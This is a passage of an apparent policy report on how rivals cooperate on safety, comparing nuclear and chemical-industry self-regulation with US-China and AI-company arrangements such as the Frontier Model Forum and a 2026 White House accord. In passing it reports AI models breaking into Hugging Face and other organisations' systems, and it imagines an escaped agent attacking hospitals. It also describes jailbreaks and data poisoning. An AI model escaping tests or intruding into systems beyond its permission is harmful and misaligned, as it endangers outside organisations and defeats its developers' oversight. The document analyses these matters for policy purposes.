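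The public doesn't see the grades INPO gives nuclear plants. INPO argues that plant staff speak freely to inspectors only if the results stay private, and it spent nine years in court defending that privacy against the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In 1985, a review commissioned by the industry recommended that INPO name the best and worst plants. The industry rejected that recommendation and accepted all the others. Stoneturn Consultants think publishing the grades would give INPO more power. They may be right, but it could also make staff less candid, and inspectors depend on what staff are willing to admit.

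The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can close them, sees INPO's assessments. Rees calls it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), mention two cases in which INPO chose to reveal its assessment to the commission. In one of them, the commission inspected the plant itself and ordered it to shut down.

Insurance adds a financial penalty for running a plant badly. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It insures only INPO members and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, a badly run plant could cost all the others money, which gives them a reason to support tough inspections. In 1992 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body,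 suggested going further by publicly naming persistently poor performers and threatening to cancel their insurance.

Nuclear plants became much safer after Three Mile Island. Stoneturn Consultants report that the average radiation dose among exposed workers fell by more than 90 percent, and that serious injuries and illnesses are four to five times rarer than in fossil fuel plants. It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because the regulator became stricter over the same period and many managers arrived from the nuclear navy with its habits of discipline. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought INPO was central to the change, and perhaps the most important factor. But a near disaster occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, and later reviews found that the regulator and the plant could have prevented it by following established procedures.

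### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry had a similar problem with its reputation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its roughly 180 members. According to Nash, who compared such programmes, trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

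Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Companies shared these practices at workshops but set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each year, every company sent the association an assessment of its own progress, signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to verify.

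King and Lenox tested the programme with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The US government already required these plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and the type of chemicals it made. This let them see whether members were cleaning up faster than other companies.

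Companies that joined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the simplest comparisons, they also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference in improvement is no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox control for fixed differences between plants or companies, so they are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it didn't make its members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990, but the faster improvement came almost entirely from companies outside the programme.

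There are more charitable explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have drawn attention to companies that stayed out and pushed them to improve. King and Lenox measured only toxic emissions, but the codes also covered accidents and worker safety.

Even so, Responsible Care lacked force. The association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law discouraged it from punishing members, since rivals who agree on penalties can look like a cartel. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists the resulting weaknesses: poor performers may join to hide among good ones, members may sign up and then not do the work, and companies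 outside can enjoy the better reputation without contributing. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme.

Pollution also endangered the companies in a different way from the public. It hurt them mainly by damaging the industry's shared reputation, which they could repair with publicity as well as with cleaner plants. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish have no such alternative, because changing public opinion doesn't bring back the fish.

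The association later made the programme stricter. A defender quoted in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether these changes helped.

### What the successful cases had in common

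| Case | Shared danger | Exchanged | Withheld | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and accidents agreement | War by mistake | Warnings and explanations | Weapon designs and plans | Nobody | Long-lasting; effect on the risk of war unknown |
| Nuclear locks | Unauthorised launch | Basic designs | Anything revealing how weapons work | Nobody | Shared early with Moscow, later refused to China |
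| Nunn-Lugar | Theft or sale of weapons | Money and equipment for access | Warhead designs | American auditors, at some sites | Large reductions; Russia withdrew |
| INPO | Another reactor accident | Inspections, grades and lessons from mishaps | Grades, from the public | Peers, regulator and insurer | Much safer plants, though not through INPO alone |
| Responsible Care | Loss of public trust | Management practices | Independent proof of results | The companies themselves | No faster improvement among members |

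All of these arrangements, including the one that failed, followed a disaster or near disaster. Such a shock can get rivals to negotiate, but what they agree to matters more.

In the cases that worked, the parties could help each other without giving up what they competed over. Nuclear rivals could send hotline messages without revealing their warhead designs. American utilities had little to lose by showing each other how they ran their reactors, because most had regional monopolies and didn't compete for customers.

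Outside checks mattered where a party could gain by doing less than it had promised. The Soviet Union had little reason to leave its weapons unlocked or to let an accident look like an attack, so those arrangements operated without inspectors. A utility or a chemical company could save money by neglecting safety and still benefit from its industry's good reputation. INPO had informed inspectors and a regulator that could act on their findings, while Responsible Care had neither. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They base this partly on comparing only two industries, which also differed in their number of companies and in how much they competed, so the conclusion is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule.

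### How far the cases apply to AI

For the American and Chinese governments, the closest precedent is the 1971 agreement. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese military network, China could mistake the accident for an attack. The United States would want to explain quickly, as a nuclear power would after an accidental launch. An incident channel, an agreed line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, could therefore be useful even without inspectors. But its messages would be harder to believe than messages about an accidental launch. Everyone can see where a missile came from and whether it exploded, whereas a government could blame a deliberate hacking operation on a runaway agent, and its rival might be unable to tell.

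AI also changes much faster than reactors do. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, and the plant changes little in that time, but an AI company may replace its best model several times. Inspectors would have to work inside the company more or less continuously, and their standards would need constant revision. AI safety methods may also be harder to share than nuclear locks. The United States could share the locks while they were simple and separate from the rest of the weapon, but many AI safety methods may be part of how a model works from the start.

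Dangerous work is also easier to hide in AI. A reactor is a large, licensed building at a fixed address, so it would be hard to run one secretly, but a company can train or test a dangerous model in the same data centre that serves its customers. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because a law already required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they doubt that anyone could do a comparable study in many other industries. Without similar reporting on AI incidents and safeguards, a weak programme could look successful for years.

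AI companies could most easily copy INPO's exchange of lessons from mishaps. Anthropic's search of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in is an example of what such an exchange can achieve. But AI companies compete much more directly than utilities did, so they have more to lose by letting a rival's staff inspect their work. The United States also has no AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses frontier models and can shut them down. Until it does, a purely voluntary scheme for AI safety would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

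An insurer might supply some of the missing pressure. Saeri and colleagues name insurance and liability as possible ways to hold those responsible for AI risks to account. AI developers could form and jointly own a mutual insurer, as the utilities did. This would give each company a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but it could also weaken the company's interest in its own safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 10 percent chance a year of an accident that costs them 100. A company without insurance saves an average of 10 a year by eliminating its risk. If the five share every loss equally, each company still expects to pay 10 a year, but it saves only 2 by eliminating its own risk, and another 2 for each rival that does the same. Sharing losses therefore gives each company less reason to make its own systems safe and more reason to care whether its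 rivals' systems are safe.

The insurer can correct this by charging each company according to its own risk. If inspectors found that a company had a 10 percent chance of an accident, it would pay 10, and a company that eliminated the risk would pay nothing. The insurer therefore needs something like INPO's inspections before its premiums can make anyone safer. In the earlier example of two companies that each choose whether to protect themselves, a surcharge of slightly more than 6 on an unprotected company would remove the bad equilibrium.

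Premiums for AI accidents would be much harder to set than nuclear premiums. Nuclear insurers know what a reactor costs and have decades of records, while nobody has good data on how often AI accidents happen or how bad they could be. With only a handful of frontier companies to insure, one large claim might ruin the insurer. The statement in the Senate hearing raises the same worry about nuclear operators, whose deferred premiums fall due when they may be least able to pay. No insurer could cover the worst disasters.

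Insurance also works only if companies are liable for harm to outsiders, because otherwise they have little reason to buy cover against it. Even a liable company might accept a higher premium if it expects a huge gain from coming first. The threat of losing cover would be stronger, but only if the law, or the company's lenders and customers, required it to have insurance to operate.

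## Choosing what rivals can safely work on together

Sharing locks for nuclear weapons with a rival became riskier once explaining them meant revealing part of the weapon's design. AI safety research raises the same problem, because some of it would protect both sides but some would also help a rival build stronger systems. Bucknall and colleagues offer a framework for telling the two kinds apart.

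### Why rivals cooperate and how it can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. They may face a risk that neither can manage alone, as when the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. The leader may gain by giving away a safety device, as with the locks. Rivals may want to make each other more predictable, as with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Finally, a project such as the International Space Station may cost too much for one country.

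The first three reasons apply to AI safety better than the last. Leading AI companies can afford their own safety research, and sharing costs doesn't guarantee progress. ITER, a fusion project that rival powers fund jointly, is nine years behind schedule. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) likewise predicts that the two countries will want to cooperate mainly to avoid an accidental war and to stop misuse that neither could contain, such as a rogue group developing a new weapon of mass destruction.

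Researchers sometimes work with colleagues in rival states without waiting for their governments to cooperate. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has remained the largest since, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Meanwhile, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the two governments as further apart on AI governance than at any point in the past decade.

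Cooperation on AI safety can backfire in four ways:

- It can make AI more capable everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, improves performance as well as safety.
- It can help a rival catch up. RAND points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train that ability into a model. Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, and these are especially useful to Chinese developers who lack advanced chips.
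- It can expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack could do to a country's networks may need to know how those networks are built.
- It can give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

A country in the lead may worry most about the second of these. If research would make AI more capable everywhere, that could be a reason not to do it, even alone.

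### How four research areas score

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas on these risks. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
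|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

They judge protocols and verification the most suitable, and infrastructure and evaluations the more difficult, though they don't advise rivals to avoid either.

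Protocols are good candidates for cooperation because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The main danger is that states and companies will use standards bodies to promote their own interests, as they often do. Verification is fairly safe because rivals can decide in advance which facts to check. Open Skies aircraft, for example, carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works, and a rival that helps design the checking system could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

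Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get a model's best performance, and their methods can also improve the model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. Infrastructure has so many uses that a rival could use a shared computing cluster for harmful purposes, though its partners might notice.

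Bucknall and colleagues based the scores on their own judgement and rated only the risks of cooperating, leaving the benefits of each area for later work. A project with a low score may therefore be harmless but not very useful. For example, protocols that record common knowledge may add little safety. Verification could make a serious agreement possible, but it is still immature. Methods for proving that software meets a specification don't yet work for language models.

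### When safer technology makes rivals more reckless

Sharing safety knowledge could also increase the overall risk, even if it makes a system safer. A rival that had held back from using the system only because it was dangerous might decide to use it once it was somewhat safer. Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows when this effect outweighs the benefit of the safety improvement.

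In the model, two states race to use a new technology that could cause a disaster for both. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a milder version it understands better, or wait. The milder version is safer but less likely to win the race. A state may learn more after each round, and once it has fully mastered the technology, it can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −1, where *e* is the enmity between the states.

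The results below are new calculations from the paper's model for two states that are level and have not yet mastered the technology. They use failure rates from two of the paper's charts, in which the milder version causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and fails harmlessly 50 percent of the time, while the most powerful version fails harmlessly only 5 percent of the time. After each round, a state has a 25 percent chance of advancing its knowledge, and whoever uses the more powerful version gets to try first.

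| Chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster when used | Chance the race ends in disaster, low enmity (*e* = 0.3) | Chance the race ends in disaster, high enmity (*e* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is low, reducing the most powerful version's chance of disaster from 30 to 20 percent more than doubles the overall danger. If both states use the milder version, each has an expected value of −0.224. A state that switches to the most powerful version alone has an expected value of −0.014 minus that version's chance of disaster. Each state therefore gains by switching once that chance falls below 21 percent, and then both switch. Safety research has to lower the chance to about 8 percent before the race is as safe as it was at 30 percent.

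With high enmity, the states hold back only if the chance of disaster is above about 34 percent. At 30 percent they are already using the most powerful version, so any safety improvement makes the race safer. The argument against sharing safety knowledge is therefore weakest when the rivals are bitter enemies. Lower enmity is still better overall, because in this model greater enmity never reduces the danger.

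The paper reports a similar pattern when one state is ahead. With low enmity, both states use the most powerful version they can if its risk is below about 17 percent and wait if it is above about 20 percent.

The argument holds under fairly narrow conditions. The rivals must be avoiding their most powerful option because of the danger, they must have a milder option that works reasonably well, and the new knowledge must remove only part of the danger. They must also trust each other to hold back. At a 30 percent risk and low enmity, there is also an equilibrium in which both states use the most powerful option, and safety knowledge helps if they are already in it.

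Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give fully autonomous weapons as an example of an option that states might be holding back from. When they wrote, major military powers had not fielded these weapons, partly because they feared accidental escalation, and a moderate safety advance might have led them to do so. The argument seems weaker for ordinary language models, which companies release anyway. In Gan's model of three racing companies, extra safety spending made the companies speed up, but the chance of catastrophe still fell.

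All this is theory, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that it may sometimes be better to wait to share safety research until it removes most of the danger, but they don't conclude that states should keep it secret. Researchers could also make the milder technology safer, which would give states a better alternative to the riskier one.

Sharing may also help a rival catch up, which isn't always bad for safety. In the same model, a highly hostile follower that would gamble on a risky technology while behind can compete more safely once it has caught up. If hostility is only moderate, or the follower is too weak to win, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

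A leader might also persuade a follower not to pursue one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and find that both sides can have reason to keep it without outside enforcement. When the prize for winning is large, however, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. An American lead of a few months may be too small.

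### Five questions to ask about a proposal

A proposal for cooperation has to offer some benefit before its risks are worth examining. That suggests asking these questions in order:

1. Would the danger hurt both rivals?
2. Would the rival end up safer, even if it responded by moving faster?
3. Could the rival use the work to build more capable AI sooner than it would have alone?
4. Would the work reveal secrets, about AI or anything else?
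5. Would it give the rival a chance to steal, sabotage or deceive?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the rivals should drop the proposal, even if its risks are low. If the answer to any of the others is yes, they should try to narrow the proposal and then ask the second question again, because removing everything sensitive may leave a project that no longer makes anyone safer.

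The table applies the questions to four candidates for cooperation between the United States and China. The answers are rough judgements.

| Candidate | 1. Shared danger? | 2. Rival safer? | 3. More capable rival? | 4. Secrets revealed? | 5. Chance to do harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Yes, if the harm can spread | Yes, if the warning is early | Hardly | Few, if it describes effects and not methods | Some, through false reports | Start here |
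| Common test methods | Yes, for accidents and misuse by third parties | Only if the rival acts on the results | Yes, if they include ways to get more out of a model | Many in biology and hacking, few elsewhere | Little | Share formats and harmless tests |
| A technique that makes models safer | Usually | Depends on how much danger it removes | Often | Depends on whether it can be separated from the model | Little | Decide case by case |
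| Joint testing of unreleased models | Yes | Probably, if testing finds flaws in time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test separately and compare results |

Incident warnings are the best candidate for cooperation because a useful warning can be short. If an AI agent escapes and starts attacking hospitals, the other country needs to know what it is attacking and how to recognise it, but not how it was trained. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who should hear about it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, although the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

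Rivals should sort test methods by risk before sharing them. The software that runs tests and records results is fairly harmless to share, and an international network of AI safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean tools in a joint trial. Tests for false or biased answers reveal little sensitive information, and testing a model in many languages benefits from foreign expertise. A precise test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is riskier to share, because it contains specialist knowledge and would let a malicious developer measure whether a model is getting better at the task.

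Whether to share a safety technique depends largely on whether it can be separated from the model. A program that watches a model's outputs for signs of an attack may be fairly easy to separate, whereas a new training method may improve the whole model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could jointly test such monitoring programs without most of the risks of testing the models themselves. The hardest question is how sharing a technique would affect what a rival deploys. A technique that prevents half of all failures could do more harm than good if the rival had been waiting for it before deploying something dangerous.

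Joint testing of unreleased models might find flaws that neither side would find alone, but it would give a rival access to a country's most valuable systems. Close allies can accept this, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping access to American models out of talks between the two countries altogether.

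Each country could instead test its own models by an agreed method and exchange the results. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this kind of coordination, in which the parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. Testing in parallel protects secrets, but it leaves each side unsure whether to believe the other's results. That is one reason to work on verification before anyone needs it.

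Joint testing is less daunting for two companies in the same country, because the secrets at stake are mostly commercial. An external evaluator can also examine both companies' models without showing either company the other's.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Several Chinese scholars have reached similar conclusions about where to start. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects five essays for a Tsinghua University think tank that also does research for Chinese ministries. Xiao Qian, the think tank's deputy director, proposes better channels for communicating about major AI incidents and joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Sun Chenghao would begin with less sensitive civilian matters. On military AI, he would build on the principle both presidents accepted in November 2024, that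 humans must control nuclear weapons, and he would not rush into technical cooperation.

Dong Ting describes a danger that American proposals often leave out. A fake video could cause a diplomatic crisis within hours, long before experts can establish where it came from. She suggests that the two governments consult for a few hours before responding to such a video, and make their technical labels for AI-generated content readable on both sides. The labels would be a form of verification, and they should do well on the five questions because they reveal a video's source without revealing how the model that made it works.

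Qi Haotian of Peking University applies coopetition to military AI and distinguishes three levels at which armed forces use it. At the tactical level, AI speeds up intelligence work, guides unmanned weapons and improves logistics. Competition is most direct here, though the effects of each application are fairly limited. At the level of a whole theatre of war, AI combines information from many sources and helps commanders coordinate their forces. Fighting may then move too fast for people to control, and an isolated incident could become a larger confrontation.

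At the strategic level, better reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then be tempted to use its forces first, for fear of losing them. Qi thinks this technology gives the two countries a reason to compete, because each wants the advantage, and a reason to cooperate, because both would suffer if it led to a nuclear war. He thinks neither is likely to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative.

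This complicates the first of the five questions. Rivals share the danger of escalation, but they are also competing for the capability that creates it. They can therefore agree more easily on how to handle an accident than on which weapons not to build. Qi thinks they might eventually share some testing practices and safety information, but warns that recognising a common risk doesn't by itself overcome suspicion.

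Rivals would use his proposed incident channel to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading, leaving blame for later. A message would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender was about the cause, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain it. None of this would help a rival build better AI. A government could still lie about the cause, but the other details would help its rival check part of the story and protect itself.

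The essays in the Tsinghua collection are better evidence of what Chinese experts are willing to discuss than of what their government would accept. Much of the change they propose would also fall to the United States. Xiao, for example, argues that Washington must stop treating China only as a strategic rival, but says little about what China would have to disclose.

American proposals cover some of the same topics as these but differ on some of the terms. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without trying to negotiate an arms-control deal. They would exclude export controls and open-source policy. That could keep disagreements over those issues from blocking the exchange, but Chinese participants may find it hard to avoid mentioning chip restrictions when they discuss AI safety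 with the government imposing them.

Proposals that fail the test today may pass it later, particularly after a serious accident. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarizes a RAND paper on how to prepare for this. According to the summary, the paper assumes that keeping the option of future engagement with China serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. American officials could begin preparing without China's consent. They could decide now which tests they would share, remove the sensitive parts and draft a form for incident warnings, so that they would not have to work out during a crisis what is safe to reveal.

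## Agreements between competing AI companies

Companies in one country can often cooperate sooner than rival governments, partly because the companies share a legal system. American AI companies have agreed to exchange warnings about misuse, and two of them have tested each other's models. No public agreement commits any of them to develop AI more slowly, although several of their chief executives say they favour slower development.

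### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit, launched in July 2023, that brings leading AI developers together to work on safety and security. Its executive director named six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese company is among them.

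In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in models or their safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
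- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell each other who the attackers may be and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

A company that reports a jailbreak to its rivals gives up very little. It could have kept quiet and let a rival's model fail, but the same prompt may work on its own next model, and it gets its rivals' warnings in return. Reporting a capability of concern reveals more, because telling rivals what an unreleased model can do also shows them how far ahead the company is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

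It isn't clear whether members must tell each other about their own accidents. None of the three categories clearly covers accidents, though a model that breaks out of a test would show both autonomy and hacking ability. A public disclosure that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

The sharing is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers. The full agreement isn't public. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it.

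Little is known about how much the members of the Frontier Model Forum share. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. This account comes from the Forum itself, whose members support the scheme. The Forum depends on what each company chooses to report, unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, which sent inspectors to look for problems.

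Companies may still be holding back information. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing. It also suggested bringing in experts from cybersecurity, which has more established ways of exchanging warnings, and noted that a developer could brief a government agency on a new capability or early test results.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, an article for business customers that cites Bloomberg. The three companies shared ways to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The company that does the copying gains from distillation, so the danger is not shared. Stopping distillation may improve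 safety, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the three companies were also protecting their business.

### Testing each other's models

Letting a rival test a model takes more trust than passing on a warning, because the rival may publish what it finds. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), the companies hoped to find problems that the developer's own tests had missed. They looked for made-up facts and for misalignment, where a model doesn't do what its developers want. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results that August.

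The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes the results as mixed. Anthropic found that o3, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

The finding about o3 is the more convincing of the two because Anthropic had no commercial reason to rank a rival's model above its own. Anthropic had probably also used similar tests while developing its own models, which should have given those models an advantage. Findings about a rival's weaknesses deserve more caution because the tester chose the tests and might win customers if the rival looked unsafe.

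Neither company gave away a secret, because anyone could already use these models. Each mainly risked embarrassment, and in return had its models tested again by people who know how such models fail. But testing a released model finds flaws only after customers have been exposed to them. The models that broke into Hugging Face a year later were still unreleased, so an exercise like this one would not have covered them.

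*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have shared only released models because sharing unreleased ones could attract scrutiny from competition regulators. The companies also had a commercial reason, since a rival that tests an unreleased model learns what the developer plans to release and how good it is.

If two companies regularly test each other's models, they may become lenient, since each knows that the other will publish next. An external evaluator with no models to sell would have less reason to flatter a company or to embarrass it.

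### Withholding discoveries in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of codes that rests on different mathematics.

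Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Each plans to move its own systems to post-quantum codes by mid-2027 instead of several years from now, and its critical systems sooner.

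Anthropic and OpenAI did not agree to stop looking for weaknesses in cryptography. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked them to suspend this research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, notes that they appeared to be continuing. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

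The strength of this argument depends on how close other developers are to the two leading companies. If a Chinese company or a criminal group will find a weakness within months, defenders need to hear about it first. But if only the two leading companies could find it, each discovery creates something new for a spy to steal. Both companies found weaknesses within a few months, which makes it more likely that others will too. However, they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones, and both have unusually strong models.

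Each company gives up scientific credit by keeping its attack methods secret. It benefits from the other's silence, because if both found the same weakness, one company's publication would make the other's secrecy pointless. A promise not to publish attacks is easier to police than most, since everyone would notice a violation, but neither company can easily see how well the other restricts access inside its offices or whether its new safeguards work.

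A public warning requires even less of companies. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they warned organisations had only months to prepare and called for collective action to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. The letter may have done some good, but signing it required almost no sacrifice from the companies, and some of them sell defences against such attacks.

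### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the new term.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

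1. Internal controls monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
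4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The promise about hacking followed a series of accidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

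The accord has no legal force, creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Companies don't have to publish their audit results. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that he also talked about creating a committee of roughly ten people to oversee the sector.

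Several AI chief executives met Trump that day, but only six signed the accord. Of the signatories, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, while xAI and Nvidia do not. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum but did not sign, so any standard the signatories agree on will leave out these two large companies, as well as every Chinese developer.

A signatory spends some money and gives up some freedom in how it runs its controls. In exchange, five other companies promise to accept similar burdens, and the signatory may have a better chance of avoiding stricter regulation. The nuclear utilities also hoped to avoid stricter regulation when they founded INPO. Unlike the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme, the accord requires an outside check, but as with that programme, nobody can punish a company that signs and then does little.

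Using the model of three racing companies, Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each company can still put as much computing power as it likes into capability research, so it gains as much as before from speeding up.

The audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work. If they made safety research 25 percent more productive and the companies did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tries, this speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but companies could still choose their own speed.

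The accord doesn't mention speed, so the conclusion about it follows almost directly. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, and they could slow a company down in practice. If an auditor found that a company couldn't detect its own models' hacking attempts, the board might delay a release until the company could. But nobody outside the company can require a delay under the accord.

### Calls to slow down together

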